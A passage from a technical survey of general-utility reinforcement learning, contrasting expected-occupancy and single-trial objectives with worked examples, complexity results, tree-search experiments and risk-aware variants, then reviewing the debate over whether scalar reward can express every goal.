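The inequality is strict if U is strictly concave and d̂_K varies. Scoring the expected occupancy then overestimates the expected score for any fixed number of runs. The inequality reverses if U is convex. As K grows, d̂_K approaches d, and the two scores converge if U is continuous.

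Mutti and colleagues check the standard objectives and find that the two scores can differ for imitation, exploration, skill discovery and risk aversion. They say the scores agree under linear constraints, which is correct as long as the limit applies to the expected cost and not to the cost of every run.

### A fork with no way back

Santos and colleagues use a simple example to prove that the two objectives can differ under discounting. The agent starts at a fork, goes left or right with equal probability, and stays in the branch it enters. The utility is U = −‖d‖², where d lists the shares of time the agent spends in each of the three states, so U is higher when the agent spreads its time more evenly.

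With γ = 0.9, the expected occupancy is 0.1 at the start and 0.45 in each branch, so the expected-occupancy score is

−(0.1² + 0.45² + 0.45²) = −0.415

In every run the agent spends 0.1 of its time at the start and 0.9 in one branch, so no single run matches the average. Each run scores −(0.1² + 0.9²) = −0.82.

Let q be the fraction of K trials that go left. The empirical occupancy is then 0.1, 0.9q and 0.9(1 − q). The expected value of q² + (1 − q)² is 1/2 + 1/(2K), so the finite-trial score is −0.415 − 0.405/K.

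| Number of trials K | Finite-trial score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.820 | 0.405 |
| 2 | −0.618 | 0.203 |
| 10 | −0.456 | 0.041 |
| 100 | −0.419 | 0.004 |

An agent that always goes left scores −0.82 under both objectives. An agent that tosses a coin to choose a branch does much better on expected occupancy but no better on the single-trial objective. It still spends each run in one branch, so the coin toss doesn't help someone who deploys a single agent.

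### Correcting an imbalance takes memory

At the fork, the agent cannot even out its visits. When an agent can, the two objectives can rank policies in opposite orders. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) uses an agent that starts in room B or room C with equal probability. From either room it goes to a hall, where it chooses which room to enter next. The utility is −(d(B)² + d(C)²), which is highest when the agent divides its time equally between the rooms. With γ = 0.9, that maximum is −0.1385.

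| Choice in the hall | Expected-occupancy score | Single-trial score |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a fair coin each time | −0.1385 | −0.1530 |
| Fixed schedule: C, B, C, B, … | −0.1395 | −0.1445 |
| Alternate, beginning with the room it did not start in | −0.1385 | −0.1400 |

The coin gets a perfect expected-occupancy score because B and C are equally likely at every visit. But in a single run, the agent may enter the same room several times in a row, and early streaks lower the score a lot because early steps carry the most weight. The fixed schedule prevents streaks after the first choice, but in half of all runs it first sends the agent back to the room it has just left. The third agent avoids this by remembering where it started. No policy that depends only on the current state and the time can score above −0.1435 on a single trial, because it cannot compensate for the random start.

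The theorem that stationary policies are sufficient applies only to expected occupancy. For the single-trial objective, Santos and colleagues prove that policies that also depend on the time step can beat every stationary policy, and that policies that depend on the history can beat both kinds.

Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2023) had already proved, in *Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials*, that some deterministic history-dependent policy is always optimal for a single run with a fixed number of steps. Memory matters when the best action in a state depends on how the agent got there. An agent without memory cannot tell the histories apart, so the best it can do is randomise, and it will sometimes choose the wrong action. An agent that remembers does not need to randomise. For exploration, the best stationary policy under expected occupancy often has to be random, whereas in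 a single run randomness only makes up for missing memory.

Mutti and colleagues showed the effect in 2022 in three very small environments, running each policy 1,000 times. In the exploration task, an agent moves among three states for six steps. The policy that is best for a single trial visits them evenly in every run, while the policy that is best for expected occupancy randomises in all three states, so some of its runs are uneven. In the imitation task, the expert spends a third of its time in one state and two thirds in another. The single-trial policy matches this split exactly in every 12-step run, while the expected-occupancy policy sometimes does not. The single-trial policy also did better in an investment task with safe and risky assets.

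Mutti and colleagues chose these environments for their simplicity, so the size of the gap in realistic problems remains uncertain. Their theory does not settle it either. They bound the loss from optimising expected occupancy when the designer will score n trials of T steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

4LT √(2S log(4T/δ) / n)

where S is the number of states and L limits how fast U can change. The useful part is the rate, since the bound halves when the number of trials quadruples. The number itself says little about small n. With three states, ten steps, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, the bound for one trial is about 253, although under that limit U cannot vary by more than 2 between any two distributions.

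### Whether a longer run closes the gap

*The Number of Trials Matters*, by Santos and colleagues, found that one very long run is as good as many short ones only in some average-reward problems. In 2022, Mutti and colleagues had remarked in passing that the difference between finite and infinite trials "fades away" when the horizon is infinite, an idea that seems plausible because the agent has time to even things out.

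Under discounting, it fails. With γ = 0.9, the first 22 steps carry 90% of the weight, so luck in those steps has a lasting effect on the score, however long the run continues. Santos and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gap for utilities that are strongly concave, meaning that they curve downwards at least as sharply as −(c/2)‖d‖² for some positive c:

U(d) − E[U(d̂_K)] ≥ (c / 2K) Σ Var[d̂(s,a)]

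The sum adds the variances of the empirical occupancy's entries between single runs. At the fork, c = 2 and the share of time in each branch has a variance of 0.2025, so the bound is 0.405/K, which equals the gap in the table. A designer can estimate these variances from simulated runs of a policy. If they are large, the policy's expected-occupancy score is a poor guide to a single deployment.

In average-reward problems, only long-run shares of time count, and whether it matters which objective is used depends on whether the agent can get trapped. In a unichain problem, every deterministic stationary policy eventually leads the agent to a single group of states, where it circulates forever. All runs of a stationary policy then settle to the same shares of time, so a single run gives the same shares as the average over many. Santos and colleagues prove that the two objectives are equal in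 this case if U is continuous and bounded.

The fork is multichain, meaning that it is not unichain. Each branch has a long-run share of 0.5 on average, but in any single run one branch has a share of 1 and the other has 0. The expected-occupancy score is therefore −0.5, and the single-trial score is −1. When occupancy is averaged over K runs, the expected gap from the expected-occupancy score is 0.5/K.

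| Utility | Discounted | Average reward, unichain | Average reward, multichain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| Non-linear | Can differ | Equal for stationary policies | Can differ |

In one experiment, Santos and colleagues added a little noise to three small environments so that the agent could jump from any state to any other, which made all three unichain. The gap between the two ways of scoring disappeared in the average-reward setting but remained under discounting.

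The unichain result has two limitations. It does not bound how long a run has to be. If noise moves the agent from one branch of the fork to the other only once in a million steps, the problem is unichain, but a run needs many millions of steps before its shares settle. A robot that works for a year may stop before then. The result also covers only stationary policies. In the coin example, the agent that tosses once and repeats has different long-run shares in different runs, although the environment has only one state.

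Derman noted in his 1970 book that minimising a function of empirical frequencies is a different problem from minimising the same function of expected frequencies. According to Santos and colleagues, he gave no concrete example and did not analyse when the two differ.

### Adding the visit counts to the state

To optimise the single-trial objective, the agent needs to know how it has spent its time so far. In *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, Santos and colleagues put this information into the state, and they call the result an occupancy MDP. Each of its states has two parts, the original state s and a list o of running visit counts, one for each state-action pair. The process works as follows:

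1. The agent starts with all counts at zero.
2. When it takes action a in state s at step t, o(s,a) rises by γ^t and the other counts stay the same.
3. The original state changes as usual.
4. The agent receives no reward until step H, when the run ends. It then receives U of its counts, rescaled to sum to 1.

This is an ordinary MDP with an ordinary reward, so at least one optimal policy is deterministic and looks only at the current state and the counts. Stopping at step H changes the best achievable score very little if H is large. A policy that is optimal for the shortened problem scores within 8Lγ^H of the best possible score in the endless one. For γ = 0.9 and H = 100, that bound is about 0.0002 × L.

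The difficulty is that with γ = 0.9, the occupancy MDP has as many states as there are histories, because any two different histories of the same length produce different counts or end in different states. With four states and two actions, there can be 8^10 sequences of ten state-action pairs, or about a billion. A similar, earlier construction by Mutti and colleagues stores the whole history. Running counts do not reduce the number of states here, but they are easier to update and to feed into an algorithm than the whole history.

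For some discount factors, different histories can have the same counts, although Santos and colleagues state that histories and counts always correspond one to one. At γ ≈ 0.618, for example, γ + γ² = 1, so a visit at step 0 adds as much to a count as visits at steps 1 and 2 together. This does not affect the method, because two histories with the same counts and the same current state leave the agent in the same situation.

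Unless P = NP, no cleverer method can avoid the huge state space in general. Santos and colleagues prove that the single-trial problem is NP-hard by showing that it contains the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target. The agent walks along a chain of states, one for each number, and either includes or skips the number at each. The utility is minus the squared difference between the total and the target, so the agent can score 0 only if a suitable subset exists. The problem is hard even though this utility is smooth and concave and the environment has no randomness. Mutti and colleagues had already proved hardness for runs of fixed length, with a longer proof.

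The same construction shows that expected occupancy is much easier to optimise because it allows fractional choices, which turn a hard combinatorial problem into an easy convex one. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 8, and the target is 7. No subset adds up to 7, so the best possible score in one run is −1, for example by including only the 8. An agent that includes only the 8 with probability 7/8, and nothing otherwise, has an expected total of exactly 7, so its expected-occupancy score is a perfect 0. But its total is 8 in most runs and 0 in the rest, so its single-trial score is −7.

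Planning is the hard part, and learning about an unknown environment adds comparatively little difficulty. Mutti and colleagues assume that a planner can solve any single-trial problem and that U is a weighted sum of known features of the history. Under these assumptions, their algorithm's total loss over N episodes, compared with the best policy, grows in proportion to √N. The loss in ordinary reinforcement learning grows at the same rate in N but depends less on the length of the run and the number of states.

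### Searching for one good run

An agent needs a plan only for the history it has actually had, not for every possible history. Santos and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. At each step, the algorithm simulates many possible futures from the current state and counts, concentrating on the actions that have looked best so far. The agent takes the most promising action, observes the result, and searches again. With enough simulations per step, the method finds the optimal action.

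Santos and colleagues compared tree search, with 4,000 simulations per step, against random actions and the best policy for expected occupancy. The environments included three tiny examples and three standard test problems: FrozenLake (crossing a slippery grid), Taxi (picking up and delivering passengers) and mountain car, which they divided into a 10×10 grid of states. The table below shows the average single-trial cost, −U, for some of the results.

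| Task | Random | Best for expected occupancy | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration, FrozenLake | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Exploration, Taxi | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Exploration, mountain car | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Imitation, FrozenLake | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Imitation, Taxi | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Imitation, mountain car | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Tree search had the lowest cost in every task except imitation in Taxi, where it tied. In the exploration tasks, the policy that is best for expected occupancy barely beat random actions in a single run. In FrozenLake it lowered the cost by 0.03, while tree search lowered it by 0.11.

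Tree search had the advantages of both the objective and memory, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed to the improvement. Testing a policy without memory that optimised the single-trial score would separate their effects. Each result also comes from only ten runs. The main practical obstacles are that the method needs a simulator of the environment and keeps a count for every state-action pair, which is impractical in large environments.

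### Protecting against the worst run

The single-trial objective scores each run separately but still averages the scores, so a policy with excellent typical runs and an occasional disaster can score higher than a safer one. In July 2026, Santos and colleagues extended the approach for designers who want to avoid this. Their example is a robot that explores three rooms in a row, where moving between the second and the third may damage it beyond repair. A robot that attempts the third room usually explores more evenly than one that stays in the first two, but it sometimes breaks and stops exploring. Which policy is better depends on how much the designer fears that outcome.

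Their risk-aware GUMDPs replace the average with the entropic risk measure. If z is the cost of a run, −U(d̂), the measure is

ERM = (1/β) ln E[exp(βz)]

The agent minimises this quantity. The exponential gives extra weight to high-cost runs, and β > 0 sets how much. As β approaches 0, the measure approaches the average cost, and as β grows, it approaches the worst possible cost. Suppose one policy always costs 0.2, while another costs 0.1 in 90% of runs and 0.9 in the rest.

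| Policy | Average cost | ERM, β = 0.1 | ERM, β = 1 | ERM, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Usually 0.1, sometimes 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.183 | 0.216 | 0.670 |

The gamble is better on average and at β = 0.1, but worse at β = 1 and far worse at β = 10.

The occupancy MDP works here without change, because a run has the same cost in it as in the original problem. Santos and colleagues solve it with a version of tree search that compares actions by their entropic risk. For an ordinary reward, the costs from tree search closely matched those from an exact method. For other utilities, no earlier algorithm existed for comparison.

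The largest exploration test used a 10×10 grid with some squares of difficult terrain, where the agent can get stuck. Santos and colleagues recorded 128 runs at each level of risk aversion, β. With β = 0.001, the objective is almost the ordinary average, and the mean cost was 0.167 while the worst run cost 0.93. With β = 1000, the worst run cost 0.48, but the mean rose 80% to 0.30. The more cautious agent headed for a corner of the grid and avoided difficult terrain, so it gave up much of the exploration it was meant to do.

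A value of β = 1000 is extreme. A run that costs 0.01 more than another gets about 22,000 times the weight, so the agent minimises something very close to the worst case. Moderate caution can be much cheaper. On the same grid, the agent also had to imitate a demonstrator that never got stuck, with these results:

| β | Mean cost | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.106 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.109 | 0.65 |
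| 500 | 0.192 | 0.44 |

Moving from β = 0.02 to β = 1 lowered the worst cost by 0.16 and raised the mean by only 0.003, though the exact figures are unreliable because the worst of 128 runs is a noisy statistic. Unexpectedly, the most cautious agent reduced its risk by keeping to normal terrain for the first 40 steps and visiting the difficult squares afterwards, when getting stuck has little effect on a discounted occupancy. A designer who worries about the robot getting stuck at any time would not consider this cautious.

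In a third task, the agent had to bring two resources home, and the more important one lay near enemies. At β = 8, the agent was never defeated, but in 82% of runs it brought home either nothing or only the less important resource. The designer therefore has to choose β to suit the task, and has no obvious way to do so without looking at the resulting behaviour.

### When the average is the right thing to score

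Expected occupancy is a good objective when the designer cares about the combined visits of many independent runs. Suppose a company sends 1,000 survey drones to the fork and needs about the same amount of data from each branch. It doesn't matter that each drone sees only one branch. The gap between the two scores is 0.405/1,000, or about 0.0004, so the company loses almost nothing by optimising expected occupancy, which is far easier.

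Having many runs does not by itself justify scoring their average. If every household robot has to explore its own house, each run should be scored separately, even with a thousand robots, because good coverage in one house does not make up for poor coverage in another. Mutti and colleagues make the same point about self-driving cars, which have to keep their passengers safe on every trip.

The runs also have to be independent. If the drones' choices have a correlation of ρ, perhaps because they all respond to the same wind, the gap at the fork becomes

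0.405 × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

With ρ = 0.1 and 1,000 drones, the gap is about 0.041, a hundred times the gap for independent drones, and adding more drones will hardly reduce it. The problem is severe for trading programs that face the same market.

For small groups, the best policy depends on whether the agents can coordinate. Mutti and colleagues compare several arrangements. If the trials happen one after another and the agent remembers the earlier ones, or if the agents act at the same time under a central controller, the group is equivalent to a single agent in a larger environment, and a deterministic policy is optimal. Two coordinated drones at the fork can take one branch each and score −0.415. If the drones follow the same policy and cannot communicate, randomizing helps. Any deterministic policy sends both the same way and scores −0.82, while tossing coins scores −0.618 because the drones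 split up half the time.

Expected occupancy is also the right choice when the designer cares about the probabilities themselves. A clinic with one spare appointment may want two patients to have an equal chance of getting it. Only one patient can get it in any run, so both possible runs are unequal to the same degree. A single-trial objective that treats the patients alike therefore gives a fair lottery the same score as always choosing the first patient. Similarly, a guard may need to be unpredictable to a burglar, but no single night's route is unpredictable in itself. Mutti and colleagues observed in 2022 that finite-trial objectives are better at ranking runs but worse at ranking policies. The single-trial objective is a function of trajectories, so it cannot express a probability threshold.

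## The case that scalar reward is enough

The single-trial objective scores each run and averages the scores. According to an old argument, every rational goal has this form, and several researchers have worked out when the score can be a sum of rewards. If the argument is right, a designer should not want goals that can be expressed only as a function of expected occupancy.

### The reward hypothesis and four axioms

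Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004. It equates "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" with maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal (quoted in Taha, *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*). The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out that if both this definition and the reward hypothesis are right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

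The main support for the hypothesis is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It assumes four axioms about preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes.

| Axiom | What it requires | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good | Refusing to compare justice with mercy |
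| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C does not change which is better | Preferring an apple to a banana, but not when each comes with the same chance of chocolate instead |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | Treating one outcome as infinitely bad |

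The theorem states that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function u assigns each outcome a number so that the preferred lottery of any two is always the one with the higher expected u. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, show how to find the numbers. The best outcome gets 1 and the worst gets 0. By continuity, any other outcome is as good as a lottery that gives the best outcome with some probability p and the worst otherwise, so its number is p. Independence allows this lottery to replace the outcome wherever it appears, so the value of any lottery is the expected value of its outcomes' numbers. Only the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as with temperature.

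### From a score for each run to a reward for each step

If the outcomes are complete runs, u is a function of trajectories. Bowling and colleagues note that turning u into rewards is trivial, because the reward at each step can be the change in u at that step. These rewards add up to u, but each one may depend on the whole history so far, so a Markov reward requires a further axiom.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add memorylessness, which requires that the past never changes how the designer ranks possible futures from a given state. Let x be a transition and F a future that can follow it. The functions u(F) and u(x, then F) both assign numbers to futures, and by memorylessness they rank lotteries over futures in the same way. Two such functions can differ only in their zero and their unit, so

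u(x, then F) = r(x) + m(x) u(F), with m(x) > 0

Here r(x) is the reward for the transition, and m(x) multiplies everything that comes later, as a discount factor does. The argument applies to each transition separately, so m can differ between transitions. Suppose a good future is worth 10 and a poor one 4. After a step on firm ground, the difference of 6 might shrink to 5.4, so m = 0.9. After a step across a weak bridge, it might shrink to 3, so m = 0.5. If m is the probability that the run continues, half of the runs that cross the bridge end there.

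A plain sum of rewards, with m = 1 everywhere, requires a stronger axiom called additivity. This axiom implies that a designer can optimise each part of a run while ignoring the rest.

Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires that putting transition x in front of two futures multiplies the difference in value between them by γ(x), a number from 0 to 1. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a Markov reward with discount γ(x) represents them. A constant discount below 1 gives the usual return, a discount of 1 gives total or average reward, and a discount of 0 ends an episode. The preferences determine which of these applies.

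Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had already reached a similar formula from seven axioms. Pitis applies them to pairs of a starting state and a policy, because a finished run does not reveal what else might have happened. Besides versions of the original four, the axioms require that:

- two policies tie if they produce the same behaviour from the starting state
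- the agent ranks its plans in the same way before and after it takes an action (dynamic consistency)
- changes to the plan matter less and less the later they occur.

In this version, the multiplier can exceed 1 at some steps if there is still discounting over the long run. Economists had excluded such values because the total would grow without limit if an agent repeated the same step forever. Pitis objects that this repetition may be impossible, just as a chess player can't play the same opening move at every turn.

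Pitis also gives an example in which no constant discount factor reproduces the ordering of policies. An agent walks forever beside a cliff with three parallel paths, and it can jump down to a lower path but never climb back. The utilities of the different routes look reasonable, but with γ = 0.9, for instance, the rewards that agree with the best choices put two of the routes in the wrong order. However, Pitis proves that for any γ below 1, some reward still makes the right policy optimal.

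A variable discount does not help with goals such as maximizing entropy. Expected return is still linear in occupancy if occupancy weights each step by the product of the earlier discount factors instead of by γ^t, so some deterministic policy is still optimal.

### What a designer accepts by writing a reward

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, warn that expressing a goal as a Markov reward forces it to satisfy all five axioms, which they doubt is always appropriate. Completeness, for example, requires a common scale for comparing happiness with justice, or a walk on the beach with breakfast. They recommend considering other languages for goals. But U(d) also ranks all policies, because it gives each one a number, so doubts about completeness are not a reason to prefer occupancy objectives.

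The XOR task violates the fifth axiom. If the agent takes action A in one state, the designer prefers B in the other, and if it takes B, the designer prefers A. The earlier step therefore reverses the ranking of what follows, and multiplying by a positive number cannot reverse a ranking. If the designer scores whole runs, the other four axioms hold, and adding the last action to the state makes the fifth hold too.

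Constraints on expected cost are a more serious problem. Bowling and colleagues show that constrained MDPs can violate both independence and continuity. The work-and-rest example, which limits expected cost to 0.3, shows how independence fails. Always resting ranks above always working, because always working exceeds the limit. Now suppose that each option has only a 30% chance of happening and that the agent otherwise rests. The first mixture still earns nothing, but the second earns an expected 0.3 and stays within the limit, so the ranking reverses.

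Continuity fails as well. The 30% mixture is better than always resting, which is better than always working, so continuity requires some blend of the 30% mixture and always working to be exactly as good as always resting. No such blend exists, because any chance of always working pushes the expected cost over the limit and makes the blend worse than resting, while a blend without that chance is just the 30% mixture, which is better than resting.

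Bowling and colleagues also discuss a penalty on the variance of the return. In their example, the agent receives a random first reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. With a large penalty, the best policy chooses the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. They attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and add the first reward to the state. A scalar reward can then express the best policy, but not the whole ranking, because a variance penalty also violates independence. For example, if the score is the mean minus the variance, a guaranteed return of 10 beats a guaranteed return of 0. But if each return is replaced by 0 with probability one half, the first option scores 5 − 25 = −20 while the second still scores 0, which reverses the order.

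### The dispute over *Reward is enough*

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities arise from maximising a reward in a rich environment. The paper warns against confusing this hypothesis with Sutton's. A squirrel that minimises hunger, for example, has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead thieves, although none of these is a separate goal. The paper's best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that was rewarded only for winning but learned a wide range of skills in Go and a different range in chess. The hypothesis is about which abilities a reward produces, so it could be true even if no scalar reward can express some goals.

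*Reward is enough* (Silver et al., 2021) states that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and risk-averse utilities. It treats multi-objective learning as a special case whose solutions do not usually generalise. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that scalar reward is the special case, since it is a vector of length one. They add that weighted sums miss some of the best trade-offs and that no scalar represents a lexicographic ordering.

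Whether vector rewards are more general than scalar rewards depends on how the designer combines their components. If the designer scores the vector of returns from each run and then averages the scores, the four original axioms hold, and a scalar reward exists if the state is large enough. If the designer combines expected returns, as when taking the minimum in the clinic van example, independence can fail. The mathematical part of the dispute therefore depends largely on whether a goal has to satisfy independence, although lexicographic orderings violate continuity instead.

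Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Evolution selects for reproduction alone, but the animals it produces have many drives, and they value food more when hungry and water more when thirsty. This is weak evidence against scalar reward, because a single reward can depend on hunger if hunger is part of the state.

The practical arguments from Vamplew and colleagues are stronger. An agent that receives only a total reward has no basis for adapting when priorities change, but one that learns about each component can adapt almost immediately. It can also show its overseers the trade-offs it is making. Silver and colleagues imagine that an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles ends up inventing technologies and founding a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the thought experiment in which a machine consumes all resources to make paperclips. These are reasons to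 keep several reward signals visible, but an agent could do that and still maximise one number.

Other critics attacked the claim about intelligence. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called it "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and said it lacked specific evidence. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, denied that reward maximisation explains abilities such as language and imitation. Vamplew and colleagues accepted that it explains imitation and part of language. Whether a designer can state every goal as a reward is a separate question.

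### Preferring a coin toss to both of its results

Occupancy objectives conflict with the axioms most clearly in the single state with two actions, *left* and *right*. A designer who maximises the entropy of expected occupancy is indifferent between "always left" and "always right", since both score 0. But the designer strictly prefers tossing a coin once and repeating the chosen action forever, which scores 0.693.

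Independence forbids a designer who considers two options equally good from preferring a coin toss between them. Mixing each option with an equal chance of "always right" turns the first into the coin toss and leaves the second as "always right". Since the designer was indifferent before the mixing, they should be indifferent afterwards.

The same conflict affects every occupancy objective that no reward can replace. If an agent picks between two policies at random at the start, its occupancy measure is a weighted average of theirs, so U(d) also ranks mixtures of policies. If that ranking satisfies independence and continuity, a general form of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives a linear function of d with the same ranking, which corresponds to a Markov reward. The fifth axiom is unnecessary here because a goal that depends only on d already ignores how events combine within a run.

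Subramani and colleagues make a related point in an appendix, for environments with finitely many possible trajectories. If functions of trajectories cannot express an ordering of trajectory lotteries, that ordering must violate independence or continuity. They ask whether designers gain much from more expressive formalisms, if designers should evaluate policies by their trajectory lotteries and respect these axioms.

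Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give the standard defence of independence. Suppose a coin toss determines whether the agent gets C or whichever of A and B the designer has picked, and the coin has landed but nobody has looked. If the result is C, the pick makes no difference. Otherwise, the designer wants the better of A and B. C should therefore not influence the pick. By the same reasoning, the toss in the example adds no value, because the agent will go left forever or right forever and the designer does not mind which.

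A defender of scalar reward can argue that the preference may be a mistake, or that the designer may have described it badly, for example by leaving out that the toss prevents a rival from predicting the agent. Citing psychology experiments in which people violate the axioms does not answer this defense because, as Bowling and colleagues point out, how people behave is a separate matter from how they would express a goal.

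### Fairness, fleets and limits on probability

The best-known objection to this defence concerns fairness. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond described having to choose which of two people receives a benefit that cannot be divided. Someone may be indifferent between the two recipients and still prefer a fair lottery, because it gives both a chance. The clinic with one spare appointment faces the same choice.

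Defenders can answer that "she got the appointment after a fair draw" and "she got it because the clinic picked her" are different outcomes. If holding a draw is an action that the state records, an ordinary reward for holding it is enough. But an agent that randomises internally leaves no record, and when the first patient wins, the run looks the same as if the agent always chose her. The answer also weakens the independence axiom, because any complete and transitive ranking can be made to satisfy it if the description of an outcome may include the probabilities that led to it.

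A preference for randomness may also concern many runs together. The company with 1,000 survey drones at the fork wants the fleet divided evenly. It does well if every drone tosses its own coin, but badly if one coin sends them all the same way. It is indifferent between sending every drone left, sending every drone right and letting one coin decide for all of them, as independence requires. Its preferences satisfy the four axioms when the outcome is the result for the whole fleet, and they seem to violate independence only when the outcome is a single drone's run. This case supports the defenders' view that the designer described the problem badly. Even so, no reward for a single drone's visits can replace an objective on expected occupancy here.

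Limits on probability are harder to reinterpret. If a policy is acceptable whenever it goes left with probability at least 0.5, then "always left" and a fair coin toss between left and right are equally good. But if each is mixed equally with "always right", the probabilities of going left fall to 0.5 and 0.25, so only the first mixture is acceptable. A defender of scalar reward would say that such a limit is a rough substitute for a penalty on the bad outcome, and that the designer should specify the penalty. But a regulator may set a limit because people cannot agree on a penalty, in which case the limit itself is the designer's goal.

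Other axioms can support random behaviour. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) offers an axiomatic characterisation of entropy-regularised policies, which spread their probability over several actions.

### Whether the agent keeps its plan after the toss

Another objection is that an agent that prefers the toss will not accept the result. Suppose the clinic measures fairness by the entropy of the two patients' chances of getting the appointment, and the first patient has just won the coin toss. If the clinic considers only the outcomes still possible, giving her the appointment scores 0 and tossing again scores 0.693. The same is true after every toss, so the clinic keeps tossing and never gives anyone the appointment.

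The clinic reaches a different conclusion if it evaluates its whole procedure. If it tossed again whenever the first patient won, she would have a 25% chance and the second patient a 75% chance. That rule has an entropy of 0.562, lower than the 0.693 of a single toss, so the clinic should accept the first toss.

The economist Mark Machina defended this answer in 1989 with the example of a mother who has one treat and two children. She tosses a coin, and the losing child asks for another toss, pointing out that his mother prefers tossing to giving the treat to the other child. She can reply that he has already had his chance. Insisting that she ignore the first toss assumes that what might have happened no longer matters, which is close to assuming independence itself. The child's objection therefore does not prove that her preference is irrational.

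Whether an artificial agent sticks to the result of a coin toss depends on how it makes decisions. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) describes how to turn a sequential problem into a single choice of policy, which the agent must then follow. An agent trained this way, with its policy fixed before deployment, acts on the result of the toss, but an agent that plans again at every step, as if the run had just begun, keeps choosing to toss again. To stay with its plan, it has to remember the probabilities it assigned to events that did not happen, which its current run does not record.

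### Variety within a run

Single-trial objectives do not conflict with independence, because they average scores for whole runs, which is the form in the theorem. A designer who uses entropy as the utility wants variety within the run and gives no credit for randomness between runs. The single toss therefore scores 0, the same as "always left" and "always right", while alternating scores 0.692.

The memorylessness axiom fails here because the designer prefers to go right after going left, and left after going right. Mutti and colleagues argue that most applications call for scoring single runs. This is partly an argument for the reward hypothesis, because scoring single runs replaces a goal that violates independence with one that a scalar reward can express once the state is enlarged.

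Exploration may also be a means to a later reward instead of a goal. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the agent has time to search twice. Always going left finds it half the time, tossing a coin before each search finds it 75% of the time, and searching each side once always finds it. A reward of 1 for finding the prize is enough to make the agent search both sides, as long as it remembers where it has looked. This fits the view of Silver and colleagues that abilities arise because they help an agent gain reward. However, the designer needs some idea of the later tasks, and designers often want an agent to explore because they don't know what those tasks will be.

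Silver and colleagues add that a reward maximiser may have to randomise so that other agents cannot exploit it. A guard, for example, needs to randomise when a burglar can respond to the guard's policy itself, perhaps after seeing the guard's instructions. The environment then depends on more than states and actions, so it is no longer an ordinary MDP. If the burglar instead responds by a fixed rule to what the guard has done so far, some deterministic policy with memory is best for the guard.

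### What enlarging the state concedes

Defenders can always make memorylessness hold by adding information to the state. Pitis describes the smallest addition that works, which treats two histories as the same state if they end in the same original state and the designer ranks all later plans the same way after each. For the XOR task, adding the last action is enough. In other problems, the new process may have uncountably many states even if the original has only a few. At the extreme, the state is the entire history, and Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that the four original axioms then make the hypothesis trivially true. They add that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute the reward.

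A scalar reward therefore exists for every goal that satisfies the four axioms, but often not on the original states. Changing the states can make the problem much harder, as with the occupancy MDP from the previous section, which has an ordinary reward but is NP-hard to solve.

The designer can also keep the extra information and send the agent only a number. Bowling and colleagues allow for this with what they call objective goals, where the reward depends on the designer's observations and not the agent's. Suppose the designer wants the agent to alternate between left and right, and gives a reward of 1 whenever an action differs from the one before. An agent that remembers its last action can receive 1 at every step after the first. An agent without that memory that goes left with probability p receives 2p(1 − p) per step on average. This is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.5, so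 the agent can do no better than choosing at random, even though the scalar reward expresses the designer's goal.

Adding history to the state does not let a scalar reward express a fair lottery between patients or a threshold on probability, because the record of a run does not include the probabilities of outcomes that did not occur. A designer can instead make the state a probability distribution over where the agent might be, together with the expected occupancy so far. Each action is then a choice of probabilities for the original actions. This process is deterministic, and U(d) is an ordinary reward given at the end of a long run. Every general utility can then be expressed as a scalar reward, but the agent cannot observe this state, so someone has to calculate it from the transition probabilities or estimate it from many runs.

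## How occupancy objectives are optimised

Any general utility can be written as an ordinary reward if the state records the expected occupancy so far, but the agent cannot observe that state. Most algorithms therefore keep the original states and change the reward during training. These algorithms optimise expected occupancy. Optimising the occupancy of a single run requires other methods, such as tree search.

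### Why the Bellman equation fails

Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × expected value of V(s′)

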